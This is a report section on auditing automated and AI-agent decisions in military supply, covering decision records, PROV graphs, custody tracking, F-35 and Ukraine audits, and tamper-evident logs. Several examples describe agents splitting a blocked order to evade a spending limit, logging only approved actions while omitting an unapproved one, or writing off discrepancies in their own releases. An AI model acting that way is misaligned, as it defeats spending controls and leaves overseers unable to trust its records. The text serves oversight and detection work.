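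The record must also include failed attempts. Suppose an agent tries to order 5,000 seals, a spending limit blocks the request, and the agent then sends ten requests for 500 each. Each request looks acceptable on its own, but together they evade the limit. Nian and colleagues found that existing agent tools rarely record retries, approvals and handoffs as identifiable stages of a task.

Many agent frameworks produce detailed logs, but developers designed these logs mainly for finding bugs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which user request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed the message. An auditor needs this information to judge a purchase, even though a developer can fix a program without it.

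The agent's written reasoning belongs in the record as model output because it may show which options the agent considered, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the decision.

### Drawing the decision in W3C PROV

A list of fields describes one decision well but does not show how decisions in different systems connect. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has a model called PROV that describes where data came from using three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data, such as a forecast. An activity is a process that uses or produces data, such as a stock check. An agent is a person or program responsible for an activity, so in PROV even the simple inventory program counts as an agent.

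PROV connects them with a small set of named relations. An activity "used" an entity, an entity "wasGeneratedBy" an activity, and an activity "wasAssociatedWith" an agent. The arrows run backwards from a result to its causes. This is the seal purchase, with the invented details from above:

```
Purchase request 118 [entity]
 └─ wasGeneratedBy → Stock check, 3 March, 02:14 [activity]
     ├─ wasAssociatedWith → Inventory program 4.2 [agent]
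     ├─ used → Stock position: 430 seals [entity]
     ├─ used → Reorder rule and settings [entity]
     └─ used → Forecast: 5 a day [entity]
         └─ wasGeneratedBy → Forecast run, 1 March [activity]
             ├─ wasAssociatedWith → Forecasting model 12 [agent]
             └─ used → Order history to 28 February [entity]
```

An auditor can start at the purchase request and follow the arrows down to the forecast. The database may still contain a forecast of 4 from February, but no arrow connects it to this stock check, so the software did not use it if the graph is accurate. If the order history turns out to contain an error, the auditor can follow the arrows in the other direction to find every forecast and purchase that relied on it.

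*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the provenance model to AI agents. It treats each call to a language model as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response, and it attributes the response to the agent. The relation "wasInformedBy" links a tool the agent ran to the model call that informed it. Prompts and responses therefore appear in the same graph as ordinary data.

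Souza and colleagues applied this to a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, in which an agent uses a language model to choose the control settings for each layer. One bad choice can affect later layers, much as a bad forecast can affect later purchases. They call their evaluation preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The work shows that a PROV graph can represent an agent's decisions in a chain of this kind, but not that auditors would find errors faster or more reliably with one.

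PROV's vocabulary also has no direct way to express whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents did. If one document gives the seal's shelf life as five years and another gives it as ten, PROV can record that the agent used both, but someone still has to compare them to discover the conflict.

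### Decisions to do nothing, and records that do not exist

With a forecast of 4, the software orders no seals because the 430 in stock are above the reorder point of 407. If demand then rises and a helicopter is grounded in May for lack of a seal, an investigator will ask why nobody ordered any in March. The purchasing files will have no record of the decision because nothing was bought. The investigator needs a record of the stock check that shows the stock level and the reorder point. Without it, the investigator can't tell whether the software checked the stock and found no need to order, or didn't run that night.

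Nian and colleagues regard this ambiguity as an open problem and suggest that software could record when it enters and leaves each stage of a task. For a nightly stock check, the program could log the number of items to check at the start and the number it completed at the end. If the numbers differ, an auditor knows that some decisions are missing.

Sequence numbers expose other gaps in the records. If the records run 1041, 1042, 1044, the auditor can ask what happened to 1043. The software should assign each number before it acts, or a crash may leave an action with no number. But the numbers do not reveal records missing from the end of a series or a purchase that bypassed the numbering.

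A correlation identifier is a reference that every system copies into its own record of the same transaction. It can show, for example, that the purchasing system has a record of the transaction but the warehouse does not. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) claims that a design built around such identifiers lets auditors identify exactly which records are missing. The paper's evidence is the design itself, so this remains a proposal.

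All these methods depend on software recording its own actions. If an agent sends two approved orders and a third without approval, but logs only the first two, its log is identical to the one it would have produced had it never sent the third. Nobody can tell from the log which happened. Zhao proves formally that digital signatures do not solve this problem. They can help to show whether someone altered an entry, but not whether the software failed to write one.

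The remedy is a second record that the agent does not write. In another part of Zhao's invented email case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the firm's mail gateway lists four. The gateway's record doesn't show who sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. Military supply agencies already have records that could be used for this check, including routing hub messages, suppliers' invoices and depot receipts. Staff would need to compare them with the agent's log and look for orders that appear in only one place. Each program should also have its own account, because otherwise staff may not be able to tell who placed an order.

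Most agent software has no such second record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness, the software that runs the agent and connects it to its tools, wrote the record. Readers of these records could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but even the best reader noticed only half of the changes the researchers had made to them. According to Zhao, the researchers also ran a small test in which they planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs. A log kept outside the harness exposed all 28, while cryptographic links between the harness's own entries exposed none.

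Gaps in the records affect some audit questions more than others. An auditor can disprove the claim that an official approved every order by finding one order without an approval, as long as the approval records are complete, but confirming the claim requires evidence about every order, including any that the agent did not log.

### Overwritten data, retention and cost

Business databases often store only current values. The stock table shows 430 seals on the night of the check and 395 a week later, after the depot ships 35. To preserve the earlier values, an agency can copy the inputs into each decision record or keep every past value in the source table with its dates.

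The database must store both when a fact became true and when someone entered it, because some records are corrected late. Suppose 100 seals reached the depot on 1 March without a matching order in the system, and a clerk entered them on 5 March. The corrected record shows 530 seals at the depot on 3 March, but the software had a figure of 430 that day. An auditor needs the lower figure to judge whether the software followed its rules and the higher one to judge whether the purchase was necessary.

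Copying a large forecast table into thousands of records would be wasteful, so the records may all point to one stored copy. The agency must then keep that copy for as long as any record points to it. Some designs store a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. A hash can confirm that a surviving file is the one the agent read, but nobody can recover a deleted file from its hash.

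Storing the records of simple software need not cost much. At 10 kilobytes a record, DLA's 3.6 million automated acquisition actions in fiscal 2025 would take up 36 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. If an agent's record for each action included 5 megabytes of documents and messages, the total would be 18 terabytes. Recording decisions not to buy would take more space. A system that checked a million items every night and stored 200 bytes for each would produce 73 gigabytes a year. These record sizes are assumptions, and backups and secure storage would raise the cost.

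The delay from recording an agent's actions also seems manageable. Nian and colleagues report tests of a tool called Aegis, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. The tests did not cover the cost of keeping and searching the records for years.

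It is harder to decide how long to keep records. Some parts take years to arrive, and an accident may happen long after that, so a period counted from the purchase could run out before anyone needs the records. Counting from the end of the part's service life would make more sense, although the agency must also follow any official retention rules that apply.

Keeping everything forever is risky because detailed logs can contain personal data, passwords and suppliers' prices, and a military log may reveal which units are short of parts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends limiting who can see the logs, setting retention periods and making it possible to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

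When records are lost, an auditor should not guess what they contained. In Zhao's case, any approval of one email would have been recorded on the authorisation server, but the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving it to new storage. Zhao classes the email's compliance as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure.

Researchers have tried to reconstruct events without logs, with limited success. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that an investigator can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. When all the agents' names were removed, its attribution rate was between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with no more than 4.2% for the alternatives. The method also cannot show whether an agent followed a policy, so it is a poor substitute for keeping the records.

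### What two proposals from 2026 have tested

A scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. One is auditability, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a task. Developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. The organisation that deploys the agent should adapt the logging to its use and protect the logs. Whoever coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent.

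*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) focuses more on the history of the model. Its audit trail covers the model's training data, evaluation, release and later changes. Human decisions, such as approving a version for release or waiving a normal requirement, have their own entries, which record the name of the person responsible, the reason and any conditions. Every entry has the same set of fields, including a time, an actor, an event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a flexible field for details.

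For the seals, the two proposals would give an auditor different information. The trail that Ojewale and colleagues describe would show who approved version 12 of the forecasting model, which data it was trained on and when it went into service. Its common fields have no specific place for the 430 seals or the rejected transfer from another depot, although the details field could hold them. The Singapore principle calls for that kind of information but sets no common list of fields, so two agencies could follow it and still produce records that an auditor cannot easily combine. An agency that uses a learned model to buy parts would need both kinds of record.

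The evidence behind each is thin. The Singapore principle draws on existing rules and on practices that companies such as Google and OpenAI have described. Those practices show that developers consider detailed logging feasible, but the principle includes no test of whether an outsider could reconstruct a decision from the logs.

Ojewale and colleagues showed that the basic design can run by building a software library that records training runs, datasets, approvals and requests to a model in a log, and can check whether someone has altered it. They say the library requires only modest effort and overhead but do not report measurements. Their two cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital's note-writing tool, are illustrations, and they leave studies with real auditors to future work. They caution that an audit trail can establish the order of events without proving that one caused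 another.

Zhao describes a test that could fill part of this gap, though nobody has yet run it on Zhao's method. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some fields or entries, and measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, including how often they correctly judged the evidence insufficient. A supply agency could run the same test on its stock checks by removing the forecast from some records and seeing whether auditors noticed that they could no longer explain the purchase.

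## How can an automated action be attached to an item's chain of custody?

The decision record for the helicopter seals ends with the depot receiving 298 of the 300 that the software ordered. To find the other two, an auditor needs the seals' chain of custody. A chain of custody is the unbroken record of who or what held an item, where and when, with evidence of each handover. Armed forces kept such records long before they automated any decisions, so most of the work is connecting custody records to decision records.

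### Custody, ownership and property accountability

Custody is physical control of an item, and ownership is legal title to it. Property accountability is the duty of a named person or organisation to keep correct records of military property and to answer for losses. When a commercial truck carries 20 seals from a depot to an army unit, the haulier has custody, the US government owns the seals, and a supply officer is accountable for them.

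Ownership, physical custody and accountability can change at different times. The government may take ownership of a part at the factory and leave it in the supplier's warehouse for months. A unit may become accountable for a delivery only when someone signs for it, hours after the truck has left.

Software can also change a ledger without moving anything. An entry that reads "transfer 80 seals to Depot 9" could mean that a program changed which depot is accountable for the seals, ordered a truck to move them, or did both. If it changed only the ledger, both depots' records will be wrong by 80 seals, and the next stock check will use those figures.

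### How the US military follows an item today

The requisition's 14-character document number is the main link between the records of a US supply transaction. In the invented number W81ABC61610042, the first six characters identify the unit that made the request. The next four give the date as the last digit of the year and the day of the year, so 6161 is 10 June 2026. The last four are a serial number. An auditor also needs the full date, because the number includes only one digit of the year and a unit could use the same number again in 2036, when some of the parts from 2026 will still be in use on aircraft.

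Later messages about the requisition repeat this number. They follow the common formats of the Defense Logistics Management Standards, which include separate messages for the request, the order to release stock, the notice of shipment and the acknowledgement of receipt. If a depot fills only part of a request, a suffix code separates that part from the rest. Freight staff may also pack items from several requisitions into one container under a single transport number. If nobody records which requisitions went into the container, an auditor can't trace them past the point where they were packed.

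A document number identifies a request, and any 20 seals on the shelf could fill a request for 20. To identify a particular object, the Department of Defense uses a unique item identifier, a code that combines a serial number with the identity of the manufacturer or another organisation. The manufacturer usually marks it on the part as a small square barcode. The department generally requires these identifiers for items that cost $5,000 or more and for cheaper items that it needs to track individually.

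A cheap seal would usually have no such code. Its records would show a stock number, a quantity and perhaps a manufacturing batch. If a seal failed in flight, an investigator might be able to trace it to a batch and several possible shipments, but probably not to one purchase. Marking every seal would solve this problem, but might cost more than the seals.

A release and receipt document, DD Form 1348-1A, travels with the goods. It has barcodes for details such as the document number and stock number, and the receiver checks the delivery against it. Many shipments also have radio tags. Tags on cases and pallets draw power from a nearby reader, while battery-powered tags on containers work at longer range. Readers at depots and ports send a record of each tag they detect to a tracking system. Between readers, a container's location has to be inferred.

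Weapons and ammunition need stronger evidence. The US military tracks small arms by serial number and ammunition by lot. When a carrier moves sensitive cargo under a signature service, each person who takes charge of it signs a tally record, which shows who was responsible for it on each leg of the journey.

Other countries use different forms and messages, but NATO members share a system of 13-digit stock numbers. Two allies can use a stock number to confirm that they mean the same kind of seal, but it does not identify an individual seal or the decision that moved it.

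### Linking a decision to the goods, step by step

Suppose a unit requests 20 seals on 10 June 2026, and software decides which depot will supply them. The seals come in two cases of ten, and each case has its own radio tag.

| Step | What happens | What the systems record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The unit asks for 20 seals | Document number W81ABC61610042 |
| Decision | Software chooses Depot 7 over a nearer depot | Decision DR-7301, linked to the document number |
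| Release order | Software tells Depot 7 to ship the seals | Both numbers, the stock number and the quantity |
| Pick | A worker takes two cases from the shelf | Both numbers; cases 118001 and 118002 |
| Load | A reader at dock 4 detects both tags | Both numbers, both cases, the truck and the time |
| Handover | The driver signs for two cases | Both numbers, both cases and the driver's name |
| Receipt | The unit scans one case | Both numbers; case 118001 only |

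The decision number works as a correlation identifier. Each system copies it from the previous message, so nobody has to type it. However, older systems may have no field for it, and the document number has no room for it because all 14 characters are already in use. Adding a field to a standard message would require every connected system to accept the change. An agency could instead keep a separate table that pairs decision numbers with document numbers. That would be easier to introduce, but losing the table would break every link.

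The table linking decisions to documents must allow the same number to appear in several pairs. One nightly stock check may generate dozens of transfers, each with its own document. A requisition may also pass through several decisions. For example, software may release the seals, hold the truck for a fuller load and then reroute it. If each new decision overwrites the last, an auditor will see which decision rerouted the truck but not which one released the seals.

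In the example, the handover lists two cases but the receipt lists only one. Software can detect this difference and open an investigation. All the records agree up to the handover, so the search should start with the truck and the unit's receiving area, where a clerk may have missed a case. The decision record, DR-7301, called for 20 seals and the depot picked 20, so the program did not cause the shortage.

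If goods left the depot without a matching recorded decision, someone may have stolen them or issued them by hand in an emergency, or an AI agent may have failed to log its order. If a decision has no later event, the depot may have ignored the order or shipped the goods without scanning them. A receipt dated before the loading suggests a wrong clock or an invented entry.

Each comparison needs a deadline, because a shipment still in transit is not a discrepancy. A short deadline will produce false alarms, but a long one makes missing items harder to trace. The agency should also prevent the program that releases stock from closing discrepancies in its own releases. If the program could write off the missing case as an inventory adjustment, the books would balance and nobody would look for it.

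### One handover in EPCIS

EPCIS is a data standard for recording what happens to goods as they move between organisations. GS1, the body behind most retail barcodes, publishes it. Each event describes what the objects were, when and where something happened, and why. Version 2.0 can also include sensor readings. This is the moment when the two cases leave the depot, with invented details:

```json
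{
  "type": "ObjectEvent",
  "eventID": "urn:uuid:5f0c2a1e-7d34-4b8e-9a61-3c2f8e7b1d90",
  "eventTime": "2026-06-11T09:42:00Z",
  "eventTimeZoneOffset": "+00:00",
  "epcList": [
    "urn:epc:id:usdod:1ABC2.118001",
    "urn:epc:id:usdod:1ABC2.118002"
  ],
  "action": "OBSERVE",
  "bizStep": "shipping",
  "disposition": "in_transit",
  "readPoint": { "id": "urn:example:depot7:dock4" },
  "bizTransactionList": [
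    { "type": "urn:example:requisition",
      "bizTransaction": "urn:example:doc:W81ABC61610042" }
  ],
  "sourceList": [
    { "type": "possessing_party",
      "source": "urn:example:depot7" }
  ],
  "destinationList": [
    { "type": "possessing_party",
      "destination": "urn:example:carrier:truck31" }
  ],
  "log:decisionRecord": "DR-7301"
}
```

The "epcList" field identifies the two cases, in a format that GS1's tag standard reserves for the US Department of Defense. The "bizTransactionList" field links them to the requisition. The source and destination both have the type "possessing_party", so the event records a change of custody. EPCIS records a change of ownership, such as a sale, separately with the type "owning_party", but an agency would have to add its own field for the accountable officer.

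The last line is also an addition, because EPCIS has no standard field for an automated decision but lets users define extra ones. The file containing this event would have to define the prefix "log". The US military's standard supply messages use different formats, so an agency would need software to translate them into EPCIS.

EPCIS can also keep a mistaken record along with its correction. If a clerk later finds that the truck took only one case, the depot can issue an error declaration that refers to the original event and identifies the event that corrects it. An auditor can then see both what the systems showed on 11 June and what people later established.

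### The weak joint between the record and the object

The event above shows that a reader detected two tags, but it does not prove that either case contained seals. If a worker puts the wrong label on a case, every scan will repeat the same error, so comparing scans will not reveal it. Someone has to open the case, weigh it or check a mark on the part itself to find the error.

RFID readers can also miss tags when metal or liquid interferes with the radio signal, a battery runs down, or the reader is switched off. If inventory software treats an unread tag as a missing item, it may order more of an item that is already on the shelf. The software should record unread tags separately from items confirmed missing, with the time each tag was last read.

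In a September 2024 advisory, the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that US staff who monitor weapons sent to Ukraine had "ongoing challenges" using handheld barcode scanners for their inventories. The office wanted the department to carry out a plan, with milestones, to fix these problems.

Counterfeiters exploit the same weakness. Anyone who can photograph a barcode can print a copy, so a valid identifier on a part is only modest evidence that the part is genuine. If the same identifier turns up in two places, at least one record or part is wrong, but this check will not catch a counterfeiter who uses each code only once.

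Contract terms at the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) require a supplier that did not make a part to keep documents that trace the part to its manufacturer through each company in between. These documents help investigators find where a fake entered the chain, but a dishonest supplier can forge them, and they may cover a whole delivery rather than each part in it. For some microchips, DLA has also used marks containing plant DNA, which a laboratory can test. The marks tie the record more closely to the part, but their cost is hard to justify for something as cheap as a seal.

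A 2024 draft framework for manufacturing traceability from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would link each company's records to those of the companies before it in the supply chain, so that a buyer could trace a product back through several suppliers. The links would make the records faster to search, but a buyer still couldn't tell from them whether the first company had described its part honestly.

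### F-35 parts that the government owned but did not track

The countries that fly the F-35 fighter share a global pool of spare parts, which the US Department of Defense owns and the prime contractors manage. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the department accounted for parts held at more than 50 sites, in the United States and abroad, that the prime contractors did not run. GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023) found that the F-35 program office neither oversaw these parts nor entered them in a property system of its own, and that the prime contractors kept the records.

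GAO did this work in connection with its audit of the US government's financial statements. It reviewed the rules, interviewed officials and contractors, and tried to count the losses. The program office had no complete record of them, so GAO combined the office's data with figures from one prime contractor.

That contractor had lost more than 1 million parts worth over $85 million since May 2018. The program office had reviewed less than 2% of these losses. As of October 2022, the contractor had not reported over 900,000 of the parts, worth more than $66 million, because no process existed for reporting them. The lost parts were worth about $85 each on average, but they included 34 actuator doors worth over $3.2 million, or roughly $94,000 each. The contractor had identified the loss of the doors in late 2019 and still had not reported it to the program office.

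GAO warned that the figure might understate the quantity and value of the losses, partly because the program office had no independent record of the pool, according to Breaking Defense's *Over $85M in F-35 parts are unaccounted for, GAO says* (2023). Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, said that the tally covered about two decades, Marine Corps Times (2023) reported, whereas GAO counted from 2018. "Lost" means that nobody could account for the part, or that it was damaged or destroyed, not that it was stolen.

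The F-35 program office spent about $12 million on an inventory but still could not state the cost, number and locations of the parts in the pool, according to AviationPros' *Pentagon Cannot Account for Thousands of F-35 Parts, GAO Says*. Each shipment after an inventory makes the count less accurate unless a system records the movement.

Much of the trouble arose because officials and contractors disagreed about whether the pooled spare parts counted as government-furnished property under a contract. Contractors have to enter losses of such property in the department's tracking system, but because of the disagreement, they didn't enter the lost parts. The same uncertainty affected over 19,000 parts that were waiting for the program office to decide what to do with them, some for up to five years.

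In an earlier report, GAO had already warned that the department had no policy clearly defining how it would track the F-35 parts it bought. In 2023 the department accepted all four of GAO's new recommendations. It had tried that March to add a list of the spares to the current contract as government property, but the contractor rejected the change 13 days later. The department then planned to put the requirement in the next contract and gave completion dates in 2024. GAO's latest status note, from July 2025, still lists all four as open, and the department's contact had only promised to look for an update.

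An AI agent that assigned parts from such a pool could keep an excellent decision record. An auditor could see that it chose an engine part in one country over one in another, based on the stock figures it received. But those figures would come from the contractor, and the auditor would have no independent record to check them against. Before an agency automates decisions about property that a contractor holds, it needs a contract that classifies the property and requires the contractor to report each movement and loss to the government.

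### Tracking weapons sent to Ukraine

The weapons that the United States has sent to Ukraine are harder to monitor because people often cannot reach them. US law requires the government to monitor how foreign recipients use certain American equipment. The most sensitive items, including Javelin and Stinger missiles and night-vision devices, need enhanced monitoring, which requires staff to check them by serial number within 90 days and then every year.

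Russia's invasion in February 2022 closed the US embassy in Kyiv, and American staff had resumed limited inventories inside Ukraine by October. In its first evaluation, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) found that checks were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in monitored equipment, or 59%, as of June 2023. The department's monitoring database was also inaccurate. An overdue check means only that nobody has confirmed where an item is, and Task & Purpose noted that the evaluation did not examine whether anyone had diverted the weapons.

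From late 2022, the department let Ukrainian forces count the items and report the results. Its inspectors followed up between February and August 2024 by comparing inventories with the database, checking two statistical samples, watching cargo handling in Poland and joining a site visit in Ukraine. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reported that the share of items overdue had fallen from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024. The overdue items were worth $200 million, or about 8% of the total value.

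This was a large improvement in the records, but Americans had not necessarily seen the remaining 88%. Much of the new information came from quarterly Ukrainian reports. When a report listed an item as lost, destroyed or used in combat, US staff moved it to an inactive status and took it off the overdue list. Many missiles sent in 2022 never appeared in any inventory. The inspectors thought that Ukrainian troops had probably fired many of them before anyone recorded expenditure by serial number. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the database.

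Later reports also corrected errors in earlier ones. Ukrainian forces had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used, then found them on hand at the end of 2023. Software that ordered replacements based on the first reports would have bought 421 too many. An agency that lets software act on reports from the front should record which purchases each report triggered, so that it can stop or reverse them if the report is corrected.

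Items shipped directly from the United States were easier to track. The inspectors checked 141 such items that had arrived since April 2023, and 137 were in the database within 45 days. Tracking improved after the armed services began sending serial numbers to the database's managers before shipping. Before that, the managers often learned of a weapon only when someone counted it in Poland or Ukraine.

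The records were much worse for American weapons that another country had owned before passing them on to Ukraine. In a sample of 175 such items, 52 had no inventory data at all, and staff had added 50 to the database only after receiving late paperwork or a Ukrainian count. Only one of the 50 Stinger missiles in the sample had a recorded first inventory. The US State Department approved the transfers, but nobody was required to notify both the American office in the sending country and the one in Kyiv. Of 13 such offices in sending countries, only two said they consistently knew when shipments left.

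In one case, staff added a batch of Stingers and their launchers to Ukraine's records after the State Department approved a transfer, but an American official in the sending country believed that the weapons had never left. Staff had recorded an approved transfer as a completed one. Automated systems could easily repeat this mistake if they updated stock when software approved a transfer rather than when someone received the items.

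In the other case, Ukrainian inventories included serial numbers that the database lacked. US staff began to add them, but the inventories did not show who had authorised each transfer or where the item came from. This information was often on signed papers at the transfer sites in Poland. US commanders were planning to put the papers in a digital repository but gave the inspectors no completion date. Staff had found the items but still had to search for the decisions to send them. A shared identifier would have linked each item to its transfer decision from the start.

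The inspectors recommended that one organisation notify both offices of every approved transfer, and that the sending office report each shipment and delivery. The department agreed, but the recommendation was still open when they published their report. The DoD Office of Inspector General's later *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025) assessed how effectively the department had disabled monitored weapons after they were damaged or destroyed. A record that ends with "destroyed" is reliable only if nobody can repair and reuse the item.

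The most recent public account covers April to June 2026. US European Command reported no credible evidence that anyone had diverted or misused American equipment in Ukraine, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who oversees US spending on the war. All the losses Ukraine reported occurred in combat, and the department does not count battlefield capture as diversion. The finding comes from the command responsible for the mission and rests partly on Ukrainian reports. In the account of January to March 2026, the Special Inspector General noted that security conditions and travel restrictions still hampered in-person checks.

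Ukraine's State Logistics Operator, which buys food, clothing and other supplies for the armed forces, uses DOT-Chain to handle orders and deliveries electronically. This could give Ukrainian auditors a continuous record of ordinary supplies, but it is separate from the American database for monitored weapons.

### Delivery when nobody signs

An uncrewed vehicle has no driver to hand over its cargo, and a drone may leave its load in a field and fly away before anyone arrives to receive it. The US Marine Corps used an uncrewed helicopter, the K-MAX, to carry cargo in Afghanistan from 2011, and small drones can now take blood, batteries or ammunition to troops under fire.

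A signature on a receipt is evidence that the goods arrived and shows that a named person accepted responsibility for them. Sensors can supply much of the evidence of arrival instead.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's position log | The vehicle reached the delivery point | Jamming or false satellite signals may corrupt the position |
| Weight of the load before and after | The cargo left the vehicle | The cargo may have fallen off on the way |
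| Photograph at release | The cargo was on the ground, apparently intact | A closed case may be empty |
| Tag read by the unit's own reader | The tagged case reached the unit | The tag may be on the wrong case |
| One-time code from a soldier | Someone with the code was present | Soldiers may share the code |
| Later stock count | The unit has the goods | The count cannot show where a loss occurred |

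The position log, weight and photograph all come from the vehicle, so one fault or one attacker could corrupt all three. A tag read or stock count by the receiving unit is better evidence because the vehicle's software does not produce it. A tag read may be enough for 20 seals, but for missiles it would be reasonable to require a person at the delivery point, or at least a prompt count by serial number.

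A sensor cannot accept responsibility for cargo on a soldier's behalf, so a supply system could mark the cargo "delivered, not accepted", or something similar, until a named person at the unit confirms receipt. The sender would remain accountable until then, and the system would open an investigation if no one responded within a set number of hours. Units in combat will sometimes miss the deadline, so the system should also allow late confirmations and corrections without erasing the original entries.

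While the drone carries the cargo, the custody record should identify the drone, its software version and the unit that operates it. If the drone's software changes the route or drops the load early, that action needs its own decision record, linked to the same document number as the release order. Otherwise an investigator may blame the depot's software for sending seals to a place the drone's software selected.

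Some drones will not arrive, and the loading record and the drone's last transmitted position may be the only evidence. They can show what was on board and roughly where contact ended, but somebody would have to reach the wreck to learn whether the cargo burned or the enemy took it.

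## How is the record protected against alteration, loss and disclosure?

A thief who could alter a lost drone's loading record undetected could blame missing items on the crash. Cryptography can make such changes easy to detect, but it cannot keep a device from being destroyed or correct a false entry. A supply agency also has to keep its records from an enemy while giving auditors enough access to do their job.

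### How a changed quantity breaks a hash chain

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same record always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte code. Nobody has found two different records with the same SHA-256 code, so a code that matches the original is strong evidence that the record is unchanged.

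A hash stored next to its record offers little protection, because anyone who edits the record can calculate a new hash. A hash chain makes this harder by using each entry's hash to calculate the next one. A toy version that can be checked by hand adds the previous hash to the entry's quantity, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

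| Entry | Quantity of seals | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purchase request | 300 | 37 × (0 + 300) = 11,100 | 100 |
| 2. Receipt at the depot | 298 | 37 × (100 + 298) = 14,726 | 726 |
| 3. Transfer to another depot | 80 | 37 × (726 + 80) = 29,822 | 822 |
| 4. Issue to a unit | 20 | 37 × (822 + 20) = 31,154 | 154 |

Suppose a clerk steals ten seals and changes the receipt from 298 to 288. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 37 × (100 + 288) = 14,356, which makes the code 356. The log has 726, so the check fails at entry 2. If the clerk replaces 726 with 356, the check fails at entry 3, where the code should now be 132. If the clerk corrects that code too, the check fails at entry 4, where the code should be 624.

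Once the clerk has replaced all three codes, the log passes every check. The auditor can catch the forgery only by comparing the new final code, 624, with a copy of the original, 154, that the clerk could not reach.

The toy codes are also too short to be secure. A receipt for 1,298 seals would have the same code, 726, so the check would miss that change. With SHA-256, finding a second record with the same code is far beyond the ability of any existing computer.

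### Signatures and Merkle trees

A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a mathematically related public key. Software calculates the entry's hash and signs it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the entry, but only someone with the private key can create a new signature. If the depot signed the receipt for 298 seals, its signature will not match a receipt for 288. The signature shows that a person or program used the depot's key, but not which person was responsible.

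To check one old entry in a hash chain, an auditor may have to recalculate every later entry up to a trusted code. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. Here A to D are the hashes of the four entries, and H means "the hash of":

```
              Root = H(P, Q)
              /            \
      P = H(A, B)        Q = H(C, D)
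       /      \           /      \
      A        B         C        D
   request  receipt  transfer   issue
```

To prove that the receipt is in the log, the agency gives the auditor the receipt, A and Q. The auditor hashes the receipt to get B, combines it with A to get P, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the trusted root. If the receipt showed 288, the result would not match. The auditor never has to see the other three entries.

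The proof takes two hashes for a log of four entries, three for eight, and one more each time the log doubles again. DLA handles roughly 13 billion transactions, according to MeriTalk. A tree with 34 levels of pairing has room for about 17.2 billion entries, so the agency would need at most 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes at 32 bytes each, to prove that the log includes any one transaction.

Real proofs can be larger than the hashes they contain. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took up 3 kilobytes, about three and a half times the size of the hashes alone. The same kind of tree also supports a consistency proof, which shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

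### Agent Flight Recorder

Computer scientists worked out most of these methods decades ago, and several groups have recently applied them to AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype and reports its measured overhead.

The recorder intercepts each action that an agent takes through its tools. It saves an event covering the proposed action, any policy check or approval, and the result. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model suppliers may forbid customers to log it. The recorder hashes each event, links it to the previous one and groups every 100 events into a Merkle tree. It then combines the tree's root with the previous batch's root, and a second program publishes the 32-byte result on a public blockchain. The events' contents stay in a separate store, which the operator can encrypt.

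The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The hash chain alone exposed every reordering but only nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. With the Merkle tree added, these were detected too. Neither method detected a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows each to different people, because each version passes its own checks. Comparing the versions with the published roots exposed every fork.

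The full recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to sign a message for the blockchain. A working system could sign these messages in the background.

Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network but had to assume the prices.

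The cost depends on how often the program publishes a root, so a large agency need not pay much more than a small one. If DLA's 13 billion transactions are a year's total, publishing a root for every 100 would cost around $300,000 a year at the researchers' prices, while publishing one a minute would cost about $1,200. With a root published every minute, an attacker who broke in could alter at most the last minute of records without contradicting a published root.

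Computing speed should not be an obstacle either. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a similar logging tool, reports about 44,600 hash-chained events a second on one processor core. That is over 100 times the 412 a second estimated for DLA, even though hash-chaining took 93 times as long as adding the same events to an unprotected list.

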